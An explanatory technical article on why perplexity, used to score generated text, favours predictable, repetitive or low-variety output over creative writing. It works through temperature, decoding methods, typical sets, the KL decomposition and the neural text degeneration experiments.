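# Why perplexity is a biased measure of open-ended and creative text from language models

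## What perplexity measures and how it came to score generated text

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Speech-recognition researchers introduced it in the 1970s, and developers still use it to compare how well models predict human writing. Since language models became able to generate whole passages, researchers have also used perplexity to score those passages, assuming that a lower score means better writing. That assumption is open to doubt for stories and other open-ended text, where a good sentence may be one that few people would have predicted.

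### From probabilities to a score

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, given the tokens before it. A token is a whole word or a fragment of one. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue" or "clear" is a likely word and "refrigerator" is not. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives a probability for the whole sentence. An ordinary English sentence gets a much higher probability than the same words in scrambled order, and this is the sound intuition behind treating probability as a sign of quality.

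The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and the rarer the token, the higher the surprisal. Perplexity averages the surprisals over the N tokens of a text and then undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log p(token | preceding tokens) )

Take the four-token sentence "Rain fell all night", with invented probabilities:

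| Token | Probability given the preceding tokens | Surprisal (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| fell | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| all | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| night | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The surprisals add up to 4.605 and average 1.151, so the perplexity is exp(1.151), or about 3.16. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.01, and the fourth root of 1/0.01 is also about 3.16.

The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka notes that a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, and a model that spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size. People therefore often describe perplexity as the effective number of choices at each step. Raschka accepts this only as an intuition, because real distributions differ widely from one position to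 the next.

Surprisal describes a single token that occurred, while entropy is the average surprisal of samples from a distribution. Entropy therefore describes the source of the text. A source that always emits the same sentence has zero entropy, and a source with many equally likely outputs has high entropy.

### From Shannon to speech recognition

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) introduced entropy as a measure of text. Shannon defined the entropy of a set of probabilities as minus the sum of p log p, and proved that for almost any long message from a source, the average surprisal per symbol is close to the entropy of the source. The paper also describes what is in effect a language model operated by hand. Shannon opened a book at random, picked a word, turned to another page, read until that word appeared, and copied down the word after it. Repeating this produced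 strings such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this", in which each word follows plausibly from the last but the whole string is meaningless.

Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon measured how well a person could predict English. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and got 89 of 129 letters right on the first try. From such experiments Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit of information per letter when the reader can draw on up to 100 preceding letters. Poetry, newspaper writing and scientific writing were all somewhat harder to guess. Shannon had already named Basic English, with its vocabulary of 850 words, and *Finnegans Wake* as opposite extremes of redundancy in English prose in the 1948 paper. Shannon treated predictability as a way in which kinds of writing differ,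 and did not suggest that more predictable writing was better.

Frederick Jelinek and colleagues at IBM introduced perplexity in 1977 for speech recognition. A speech recogniser has to choose between words that sound alike, and a language model narrows the choice by ruling out the unlikely ones. The lower the perplexity, the fewer plausible words remain at each point. By the 1990s, speech recognition researchers used perplexity to judge both the quality of a language model and the difficulty of a recognition task, as Ueberla (1997) describes in *Towards an Improved Performance Measure for Language Models*.

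To let laboratories compare models on a common text, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, proposed the Brown Corpus, a widely available collection of printed English. Their own model gave an upper bound of 1.75 bits per character, which they hoped later work would keep lowering. Doubts about perplexity soon followed, even within speech recognition. Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, cited much recent research showing that perplexity tracked a recogniser's word errors less closely than once thought. Perplexity survived because it is simple and quick to compute. Jurafsky and Martin still present it as the standard way to measure a language model without building it into an application, which would be a better test but is often very expensive.

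### Three measurements under one name

Everything so far concerns held-out perplexity, which is a model's perplexity on human text that was not in its training data. It grades the model, and for that purpose it rests on firm ground. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, set out the reason. Write P for the distribution of human text and R for the model. The average surprisal of human text under the model then splits into two parts:

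average surprisal = H(P) + KL(P‖R)

Here H(P) is the entropy of the human text, and KL(P‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal caused by the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Nobody knows H(P) exactly, but it is the same for every model tested on the same text. Any difference between two models' scores must therefore come from the divergence, so the model with the lower perplexity is closer to the way people write.

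Perplexity scores are comparable only when the models are tested under the same conditions. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, divide the same sentence differently. A model with longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions, so its score per token can't be compared with another model's. Raschka suggests using bits per byte or per character in that case, and adds that the amount of preceding context must also match. The corpus matters too, because a model with low perplexity on news articles may not have low perplexity on medical text. If test sentences have leaked into the training data, the score looks far better than it should.

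Researchers also use perplexity to grade generated text. Self-perplexity is the perplexity of a text under the model that generated it. Generative perplexity uses the same formula but takes the probabilities from another, fixed model, the scorer, which is often GPT-2 Large, released by OpenAI in 2019.

Using perplexity to score generated text changes what a high value counts against. Suppose the sentence had been "Rain fell all winter", and the model had given "winter" a probability of 0.08 where "night" had 0.80. The perplexity rises from 3.16 to 5.62. If a person wrote the sentence for a held-out corpus, the higher perplexity counts against the model, which should have given "winter" a higher probability. If a model generated the sentence and a researcher is grading it, the same perplexity counts against the sentence, although there is nothing wrong with it.

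When the samples come from a generator G, the entropy term is also no longer constant. Franca and Tong show that the average surprisal under the scorer R is then H(G) + KL(G‖R), where H(G) measures the variety of the generator's output. A score can fall because the text has become more like what the scorer expects or because the generator has become less varied, and we can't tell which from the total alone.

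### Why researchers grade text with it anyway

For translation or summarisation, an evaluator can compare the output with a human answer, and metrics such as BLEU do this by counting overlapping word sequences. A request for a story has no single right answer, so similarity to any one story is weak evidence of quality. Human ratings don't need a reference answer, but they are slow and cost money. Reference-free metrics, which need no human-written answer, avoid both problems. Perplexity is the most readily available of these because the model has already computed the necessary probabilities while generating the text, and some commercial interfaces return them on request. *Confidence, Not Perplexity* (Parupudi, 2025) calls self-perplexity the standard reference-free metric but argues that it is biased against creative text.

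The practice is easy to find in current work, often in papers on other subjects. Chang and Echizen (2025), in *Chronology of Multi-Agent Interactions for Provenance of Evolving Information*, hid a record of which AI agent had contributed to a text by nudging each agent towards certain words. To see how much the nudging harmed the text, they measured perplexity. It rose with the strength of the nudge, which they interpreted as a loss of fluency and naturalness. They call the measure generative perplexity, but the probabilities appear to come from the generating model, which would make it self-perplexity.

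Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, used a similar technique to mark whether an AI had edited a text or written it from a short brief. They measure text quality by perplexity but concede that it does not correspond directly to fluency or coherence as people perceive them. Under a small Llama 3 model, film reviews by people had a perplexity of about 28, while reviews that the same model wrote from a title and a sentiment had a perplexity of about 3. Judged by perplexity, the human reviews would be far worse. Chang and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the reviews' origin, since the model's reviews conform to its own distribution and the human reviews do not. They use perplexity mainly to compare marked with unmarked output from one model. That comparison is fairer, though a rise in perplexity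 still need not mean a loss of quality.

Scoring generated text by its perplexity under another model is close to compulsory among developers of diffusion language models. These models start from a fully corrupted sequence and refine many positions at once, whereas most language models write from left to right. Computing the probability that a diffusion model gives to a human sentence would mean summing over every path by which the refinement could have reached it, and the number of paths grows exponentially with length. Exact held-out perplexity is therefore infeasible to compute, so developers instead measure the perplexity of the model's samples under GPT-2 Large. Franca and Tong call this the de facto standard for reporting quality in this area, and they regard it as unreliable.

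### Decoding methods and temperature

Held-out perplexity does not depend on the decoding method, the rule that turns a model's probabilities into text, because the text being scored already exists. When the model generates the text itself, its perplexity can vary widely with the decoding method. Suppose that after "Rain fell all" the model assigns probability to only three continuations: "night" at 0.80, "day" at 0.12 and "winter" at 0.08.

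Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, which here is "night". It gives the same output each time, and it can miss a sentence that starts with a less likely word but is more probable as a whole.

Beam search is meant to fix this by keeping several partial sentences at once. At each step it extends all of them and keeps the few with the highest total probability. Because it searches for the most probable text, it can produce bland or looping output from open-ended prompts, a problem known as neural text degeneration.

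Top-k sampling draws the next token at random from the k most probable ones, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2, "winter" can never appear because it is not among the two most probable tokens. The cutoff stays the same no matter how many reasonable continuations there are.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, lets that number vary. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.9, and samples from that set. Here "night" and "day" are enough, but after a more open phrase the set might contain hundreds of tokens.

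Temperature reshapes the distribution itself. The model first computes a raw score z for each token in its vocabulary, and the temperature T divides the scores before they become probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z_token / T) / sum over all tokens u of exp(z_u / T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the probability of "winter" falls from 0.08 to about 0.01 and that of "night" rises to 0.97. At T = 2 "winter" rises to about 0.19 and "night" falls to 0.59. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy choice. Developers often combine these settings: Chang and Echizen used a temperature of 0.3 with a top-k of 1,000 and a nucleus threshold of 0.9. Settings like these favour tokens to which the model assigns high probability, so they tend to lower self-perplexity without any change to the model.

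### What counts as creative

In psychology, the standard definition of creativity, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger stated in 2012, requires novelty and appropriateness. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapts this definition to prose by requiring an appropriate expression both to make sense on its own and to fit its context. Its example "he tended at cloud finger" is new but doesn't make sense on its own. A line from OpenAI's GPT-5, in which someone says the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", is also novel but did not fit its passage. The expert writers in the study did find creativity in "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", a sentence made of quite common word sequences.

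Perplexity measures neither half of the definition. A token can be improbable because the writer chose a fresh word or because the sentence has become incoherent, and two tokens with the same probability affect the score equally.

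## Why the arithmetic favours predictable text

Some of perplexity's behaviour when used to grade text follows from its formula alone. Temperature is the easiest example, because we can calculate its effect on the average score exactly.

### What temperature does to one token

Suppose a story has reached the words "She opened the", and a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "door", 0.25 to "window", 0.10 to "letter" and 0.05 to "piano". These invented probabilities give surprisals (−ln p) of 0.511, 1.386, 2.303 and 2.996.

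A generator running at temperature T draws each token with probability q, proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the model's original probability for that token. This is the usual temperature formula with log-probabilities in place of the model's raw scores. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the substitution doesn't change the result. We then score the drawn token under p. Averaging the four surprisals with weights q gives the expected surprisal, and its exponential is the perplexity.

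| Setting | door | window | letter | piano | Expected surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.511 | 1.67 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.144 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.692 | 2.00 |
| T = 1 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 1.033 | 2.81 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.487 | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.093 | 1.244 | 3.47 |

The model is the same in every row. Only the sampling setting changes, and the perplexity doubles between greedy choice and T = 1.5.

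The pattern holds for any set of probabilities. Write β for 1/T, and Z for the sum of p^β over all the tokens, so that q = p^β / Z. Then:

1. The slope of log Z as β changes is the sum of q log p, which is the average log-probability of the token drawn. The expected surprisal is minus this number.
2. The slope of that average, as β changes again, is the average of (log p)² minus the square of the average of log p. That is the variance of log p under q.
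3. Since β = 1/T, a small increase in T reduces β by 1/T² times as much.

Putting these together:

d(expected surprisal)/dT = Var(log p) / T²

Steps 1 and 2 are a lemma in Mattei and Loureiro's paper, and they describe the lemma as standard in statistical physics. In the example, the variance at T = 1 is 0.549, so by the formula, lowering T to 0.9 should cut the expected surprisal by about 0.055. The exact cut is 0.058, and the perplexity falls from 2.81 to 2.65.

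A variance is never negative, so the expected surprisal can't fall when the temperature rises. It stays level only when the model assigns equal probability to all its options, since changing the temperature then doesn't change the probabilities. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) describes the usual effect the same way, with higher temperatures increasing entropy and perplexity.

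We could instead score the tokens under q, the adjusted probabilities that the generator used. The expected surprisal is the entropy of q, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that this entropy also rises with temperature at a single step. In the example, the perplexity would be 1.74 at T = 0.5 and 3.35 at T = 1.5, so the choice of probabilities matters little here.

Top-k and nucleus sampling have a similar effect because they delete the tokens with the highest surprisal and redistribute their probability among the rest. Keeping only "door" and "window" gives a perplexity of 2.16. A nucleus threshold of 0.9 removes only "piano" and gives 2.53.

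The calculation uses only the words' probabilities. If "piano" were a misspelling with the same probability of 0.05, every number above would stay the same. Perplexity is also only loosely the effective number of choices. At a very high temperature, the generator picks almost evenly among only four words, yet the perplexity under p approaches 6.04.

### Why the rule can fail over a whole text

The formula assumes a fixed context, but a generator's context is fixed only for its first token. After that, the context depends on the tokens already chosen, and some contexts are harder to continue than others. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) stresses that temperature sampling sets the probability of each token given the tokens before it, whereas the analogous temperature in physics governs the probabilities of whole states.

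Mattei and Loureiro give an example of a tiny language model for which the lowest possible temperature produces a worse perplexity than ordinary sampling. Its texts are two tokens long, and each token is a 0 or a 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is 1 with probability 0.51, but after a 0, it is 0 with probability 0.99. With ordinary sampling at T = 1, almost half the texts start with 0 and so have a predictable second token, and the perplexity averages 1.71. Greedy choice, which is the lowest possible temperature, always takes the slightly likelier 1 and then another 1, which gives 1.96. It misses the most probable text, a 0 followed by a 0, whose perplexity is only 1.44.

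The rule would hold without exception if temperature applied to whole texts, with each complete text drawn in proportion to its probability raised to the power 1/T. The derivation is the same with texts in place of tokens, but Z would then be a sum over every possible text, which is far too many to compute. Adjusting the temperature token by token is only an approximation, and *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) proves that it can't always reproduce whole-text temperature. In the paper's example, two opening tokens are equally likely. The first leads to two texts with overall probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and the second to two texts with 0.25 each. A whole-text temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of the first opening to about 0.58. No token-by-token temperature can move it from 0.50, because the two openings are equally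 likely when the generator chooses between them.

Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often real models behave like their counterexample, but measurements suggest that the single-step rule is usually a good guide. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had models continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs at temperatures lowered in small steps from 1 to 0.8. The entropy of the output fell with the temperature.

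### The most probable sequence is not a typical one

Lowering the temperature pushes a generator towards the most probable text, which is usually not a good example of what the model has learned. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why with a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 and is tossed 100 times. The single most probable outcome is 100 heads in a row, even though that result would look suspicious to anyone who saw it.

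If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, a sequence of 100 heads has a perplexity of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, the expected result, has a perplexity of about 1.96. About 97% of the sequences the coin produces have between 50 and 70 heads, and their perplexities run from 1.88 to 2.04, so the all-heads sequence scores better than any of them.

Exactly 60 heads is far more likely than all heads because there are many more ways to get it. All heads is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but there is only one way to get all heads and about 1.4 × 10^28 ways to get exactly 60. Together those sequences have a probability of about 0.08, compared with about 6.5 × 10^−23 for all heads.

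Information theorists call the sequences we should expect to see the typical set. For a chosen small margin, it contains every sequence of a given length whose average surprisal is within that margin of the source's entropy, which is 0.673 per toss for this coin. Shannon showed that as sequences get longer, the total probability of the typical set approaches 1 and its size grows roughly as exp(length × entropy). The all-heads sequence has an average surprisal of 0.511, so it falls outside the set unless the margin is wide. A text with low perplexity can therefore be highly unusual for its source, and a perplexity far enough below the typical value is evidence that it is.

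The analogy with text is useful but loose. The theorem needs a source that is stationary, meaning that its rules don't depend on the position in the sequence, and ergodic, meaning that one long enough sample reveals all its statistics. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, point out that most neural language models are neither stationary nor ergodic. Their predictions can depend on arbitrarily long stretches of earlier text, and once they emit the end-of-text token they stay in that end state. Without these conditions there may be no single entropy rate for typical texts to cluster around. Meister and colleagues still use the typical set as an intuition to motivate the hypothesis that people find text natural when its surprisal is near the entropy.

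*Locally Typical Sampling* also raises a practical objection. Ordinary sampling at T = 1 already draws from a model's typical set almost all the time, yet people often find the results incoherent. The model imitates people imperfectly, so text that is typical of the model may not be typical of people. The coin example therefore shows only that the highest-probability output can be unrepresentative even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne reported an example from real translation models, whose highest-probability output was usually an empty string.

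### Scoring a set of texts

So far, the scores have been for a single text or token. Researchers who compare generators usually report one perplexity for a whole collection of texts. The bias towards predictability then takes another form, because a collection can also lose variety.

The earlier splits of average surprisal into entropy plus KL divergence, for human and for generated text, both come from one line of algebra. With P again the distribution of human texts and R the model, for any text x,

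−log R(x) = −log P(x) + log( P(x) / R(x) )

The two log P(x) terms cancel, so this is true whatever P is. Now average both sides over human texts, drawn from P. The average of −log P(x) is the entropy of human text, and the average of the last term is by definition the KL divergence. The average on the left is called the cross-entropy:

cross-entropy(P, R) = H(P) + KL(P‖R)

To score generated text, we draw x from a generator G instead and repeat the step with G in place of P:

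cross-entropy(G, R) = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

Dividing each of these by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives a perplexity. Franca and Tong use the pair to show what happens if a developer simply tries to minimise generative perplexity. The cross-entropy of G is the average surprisal of the texts G produces, weighted by how often it produces them. An average can't be lower than its smallest member, so the cross-entropy is lowest when G always produces the text with the smallest surprisal, which is the scorer's most probable text.

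A perfect copy of the scorer does worse. If G equals R, the divergence is zero and the score is H(R), the average surprisal over all the texts that R might produce. That average exceeds the smallest surprisal unless every text is equally probable. The coin gives the sizes per toss:

| Generator, scored by the 0.6 coin | Entropy | KL divergence | Total | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the coin | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 | 1.96 |
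| Machine that always prints heads | 0 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 1.67 |

The machine matches the coin less closely than the copy does, so its divergence is higher, but its total is lower. Franca and Tong also show that average surprisal falls at every step towards this collapse. If a generator behaves like the scorer part of the time and emits the favourite text the rest of the time, its average surprisal falls linearly as the share of the favourite text grows. An even mixture of the coin and the machine has a perplexity of 1.81.

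A generator can lower its perplexity without collapsing into degenerate text. In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) use the same decomposition to note that if the divergence stays fixed while the entropy per token falls by δ, perplexity shrinks by a factor of e^δ. A drop of 0.3 would cut it by about 26 per cent. They also varied the temperatures of three diffusion language models between 0.875 and 1. Three combinations of settings produced three different perplexity rankings, although none of the settings produced obviously degenerate text. Each ranking therefore reflected the choice of temperatures as much as differences between the models.

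Zhang and colleagues prove that, among all distributions with a given entropy below the model's own, the one with the smallest divergence from the model is the model itself at a lower whole-text temperature. Perplexity under the original model depends on the sum of entropy and divergence, so when entropy is fixed, the smallest divergence gives the lowest perplexity. Lowering the whole-text temperature therefore reduces perplexity by the largest possible amount for any given loss of variety.

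### Why missing variety costs almost nothing

A generator that narrows its range differs from the scorer, but whether the divergence term prevents this narrowing depends on the order in which the divergence takes the two distributions.

The divergence in held-out perplexity is KL(P‖R), an average over human texts. If the model gives a very low probability to something that people write, that text adds a large penalty to the average. The heads-only machine gives tails a probability of zero, so a single tail among real tosses of the coin makes its held-out perplexity infinite.

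In generative perplexity, the divergence is KL(G‖R), an average over the generator's own texts, so texts the generator never produces add nothing. The divergence is large only when the generator produces texts to which the scorer assigns low probability.

A scorer trained on equal numbers of news reports and poems, each 1,000 tokens long, might have an average surprisal of 2.5 nats per token on the reports and 3.5 on the poems. A generator that reproduces the scorer exactly writes both, and its perplexity is about 20. A second generator writes the reports just as well but cannot write poems. Its divergence from the scorer is log 2, or 0.693 nats, per text, which is 0.0007 per token. Its perplexity is about 12, a better score than the first generator's, because it leaves out the poems, which are harder to predict. A generator that wrote only poems would get a perplexity of about 33.

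Franca and Tong give two objections to repairing the measure by subtracting H(G) from the total. The first is that the remainder, KL(G‖R), is still insensitive to missing texts. The second is that nobody can estimate H(G) from a realistic sample. In a typical benchmark of 1,024 generated texts, nearly all are different, so the simplest estimate is log 1,024 whether the generator can produce thousands of texts or billions.

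Many researchers therefore also report unigram entropy, which measures the variety of tokens within each text and ignores their order. It detects a text that repeats one word, but not a generator that repeats one text with a varied vocabulary. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Open CDLM* that, for any collection of equally long texts, a generator limited to at most three of them can have exactly the same perplexity and average unigram entropy. Each text can be plotted as a point, with its average surprisal on one axis and its unigram entropy on the other. The collection's scores are the average of these points, and a weighted average of at most three of the points can always reproduce them. When Jiang and colleagues replaced 512 web texts with 512 copies of one chosen passage, the perplexity under GPT-2 Large fell from 15.14 to 6.43 and the unigram entropy rose slightly.

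### When the writer is also the marker

Self-perplexity uses the same formulas, with the generating model as the scorer. This biases comparisons between human and generated text. Text sampled from R at T = 1 and scored by R has an average surprisal of H(R), while human text scored by R has an average surprisal of H(P) + KL(P‖R). The divergence term raises the perplexity of human text according to how much human writing differs from the model's, and the model's own text has no such term.

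In the "She opened the" example, suppose people chose the same four words but with the top two probabilities exchanged, writing "window" 60 per cent of the time and "door" 25 per cent. Human and model choices would then be equally varied, and neither would be better. Under the model's probabilities, the model's choices have a perplexity of 2.81 and the human choices 3.82, but under the human probabilities these figures would swap. The human figure is higher under the model's probabilities only because the two sets of probabilities differ. Whichever source supplies the probabilities always gets a lower perplexity than an equally varied source with different ones.

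Using a separate scorer such as GPT-2 Large removes the advantage a model gets from scoring its own text, because the scorer produced neither the generated text nor the human text. But a generator still scores better if its text is less varied or more like what the scorer would produce.

If human and model text are not equally varied, human text can have the lower perplexity. Cao and colleagues compared the average surprisal of the two directly, for models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Text sampled at T = 1 from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, had a higher average surprisal than human text. The models' surprisal per token also rose as the text went on, while that of human writing stayed level or fell slightly. Errors seem to accumulate, as one odd token makes the next harder to predict.

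The usual ways of avoiding such errors push the score the other way. Lowering the temperature reduced the models' entropy and raised their average surprisal on human text. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, did the same, and for the largest models it took the entropy below the surprisal of human text. The KL term thus always counts against human text, but a sufficiently erratic model can have enough entropy to outweigh it. Most people now encounter text from instruction-tuned models, and under these models human text usually has the higher perplexity. In an extreme case, the human film reviews in Chang, Guo and colleagues' study had about nine times the perplexity of the model's own.

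### What "bias" means

The probabilities in these examples are computed correctly, and perplexity accurately measures how predictable a text is to a model. The all-heads sequence has a perplexity of 1.67, and a human review is less predictable to a model than the model's own review.

Perplexity is misleading when people use it to measure quality. Franca and Tong describe generative perplexity as a double proxy, in which a language model stands in for a human reader and likelihood stands in for quality. A better scorer improves only the first proxy. Even a scorer that assigned the exact probability to everything people write would give its best score to the most probable text.

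A measurement is biased when its errors tend to go in one direction, so that collecting more data doesn't cancel them. Perplexity is biased in this sense as a measure of quality. If careful readers consider two stories equally good, but one is more conventional in its phrasing, a fair measure would give both the same score, perhaps with some random error. Perplexity consistently gives the more conventional story the better score. Averaging over 10,000 such pairs would estimate this difference more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

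This does not mean that improbable text is good, or that perplexity and quality are unrelated. Gibberish is bad and has a very high perplexity. Lowering a base model's temperature a little often improves its writing, because it samples fewer of the tokens that lead it astray, and the score rightly improves too. But the score keeps improving as the temperature falls further, whether or not the writing does, because the formula Var(log p)/T² does not account for when a reader gets bored.

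The problem is more serious for creativity, because novelty is half of its definition. A model trained on existing text often assigns a low probability to a new turn of phrase, and the text then scores worse because of the quality an evaluator wants to find. Novelty can also come from common words in an unexpected situation, which raises perplexity much less, so the size of the penalty varies from one creative passage to another. But among equally appropriate passages, the one with the less expected wording still gets the worse perplexity.

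## Decoding experiments and neural text degeneration

The coin example showed that the most probable sequence can be unlike anything its source normally produces. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues found the same thing in a real language model in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which also introduced nucleus sampling. The model they used is now very old, but the experiment remains one of the clearest demonstrations of what happens when a decoding method favors high-probability text.

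### Ten sources of text, ranked by perplexity

Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents it had not seen in training. The model continued each opening until it ended the document or reached 200 tokens, producing 5,000 continuations for each decoding method. The researchers then used GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of both its own continuations (self-perplexity) and human text.

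They also counted repetitive texts, which they defined as texts with a phrase of two or more tokens occurring at least three times at the end. The last column gives HUSE, a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) that is explained below. A dash means the paper gives no score.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 16 partial sentences | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
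| Greedy choice | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Top-k 40 at temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Nucleus sampling, 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Top-k 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Stochastic beam search | 19.20 | 0.32% | – |
| Pure sampling (temperature 1, no cutoff) | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |

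The rows are ordered from lowest to highest perplexity, as they would be ranked if lower were better. Beam search ranks first and greedy decoding second, although 29 per cent and 74 per cent of their texts, respectively, end in a loop. Human writing ranks sixth of ten, with about eight times the perplexity of greedy text. Of the six methods with a HUSE score, the two with the lowest perplexity score worst.

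The low-perplexity texts also resembled one another more. Holtzman and colleagues measured this with Self-BLEU, the overlap of each text with the others in its set. It was 0.31 for human text, 0.32 for nucleus sampling, 0.39 for top-k sampling with k = 40, and 0.50 for greedy decoding.

Beam search seems to loop much less than greedy decoding at almost the same perplexity, but this is partly because its texts are shorter. Average length fell as the beam widened, and at widths of 64 or more, GPT-2 Large tended to end the text right after the prompt.

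### The repetition loop

One of the paper's prompts describes scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search continued it with a sentence about the researchers' universities, then repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico until the text stopped.

To see why the model couldn't leave such a loop, Holtzman and colleagues measured the probability of a phrase after each repetition. The probability rose with each copy for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, whatever their length, and even for phrases sampled at random. A decoding method that selects probable text therefore keeps adding copies.

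Loops lower perplexity quickly. Suppose the first 20 tokens of a text have an average surprisal of 3 nats, and the text then repeats itself for 180 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.02. The average over all 200 tokens is 0.318, which gives a perplexity of 1.37. If the average surprisal had stayed at 3, the perplexity would have been about 20.

The same feedback occurs in newer models. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, repeated sentences up to 200 times in the input of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probability of the next repeated token rose steeply over the first few copies, then mostly kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the typical odds in favour of continuing the repetition ranged from about 400 to 1 in one model to about 65 million to 1 in another. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports a similar rapid saturation in pruned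 models, which have had some weights removed to save memory.

Chen and Wang also found that nucleus sampling can lock a model into a repetition loop. With a threshold of 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only one that can be sampled. If every token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.95, pure sampling completes another copy only 36 per cent of the time, while nucleus sampling completes it every time. At this threshold, between 71 and 100 per cent of the test phrases, depending on the model, stayed locked in this way through the last ten repetitions that Chen and Wang measured. None did under pure sampling. Lowering the temperature first makes locking easier, because at 0.7 a token needs a probability of only about 0.82 to exclude all others.

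Because Chen and Wang supplied the repeated sentences themselves, these percentages measure how hard a loop is to escape but not how often one starts.

### Better search does not help

Holtzman and colleagues reject the explanation that beam search produces poor text because it examines only a small part of the possible texts and misses better, more probable ones. Human text has much lower probability per token than the text beam search finds, since people rarely write many highly predictable words in a row. A more thorough search would therefore move further away from human writing.

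Machine translation provides a direct test of whether more probable text is better, because evaluators can compare each output with a human translation. Shaham and Levy (2021), in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, translated English into French with beams that kept different numbers of partial sentences. The BLEU score rose from 40.3 with greedy decoding to a peak of 40.8 with three or four partial sentences, then fell to 32.2 with 160 and 11.8 with 320. The widest beams searched most thoroughly for probable translations but produced the worst ones. Small beams work well in translation partly because they miss the empty string, which an exact search often returns as the most probable output.

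Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people do not write the most predictable text because they avoid stating the obvious, in line with the conversational maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975. A writer who made every word as predictable as possible would tell the reader very little. Holtzman and colleagues therefore doubt that larger models would solve the problem if developers kept training them to predict one word at a time.

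The experiment doesn't test this conjecture, and part of the gap can be explained without it. The biased coin also almost never produces its most probable sequence, even though coin flips don't communicate anything. Grice's maxims could still explain how informative human writing is.

### How HUSE is computed

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, designed HUSE to detect when a model never writes some kinds of text, which readers can't tell from judging one text at a time. They would give good ratings to a model that copied sentences from its training data.

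HUSE instead asks how easily a classifier can tell a model's texts from human ones. By Bayes' rule, the best possible guess is "human" whenever the text is more probable among human texts than under the model, so only those two probabilities matter. The model supplies its own. Nobody knows the human probability, so Hashimoto and colleagues ask 20 people to rate how typical the text is on a scale from 1 to 5. On sentences from Reddit, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred. The procedure is then:

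1. Collect equal numbers of human and generated texts.
2. For each text, divide its log-probability under the model by its length, and average its typicality ratings.
3. Rescale both numbers to the same spread and treat each text as a point on a plane.
4. Guess the source of each text from the sources of its nearest neighbours, leaving the text itself out. Hashimoto and colleagues used 16 neighbours and Holtzman and colleagues used 13.
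5. Double the share of wrong guesses.

If the two kinds of text are indistinguishable, half the guesses are wrong and HUSE is 1. The classifier was wrong 48.5 per cent of the time for nucleus sampling (HUSE 0.97) and 9.5 per cent of the time for top-k 40 (HUSE 0.19).

In Hashimoto and colleagues' summarisation experiments, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the score from 0.58 to 0.92 on a version of HUSE that uses only the human ratings. The full HUSE score fell from 0.53 to 0.26 because the summaries had become less varied.

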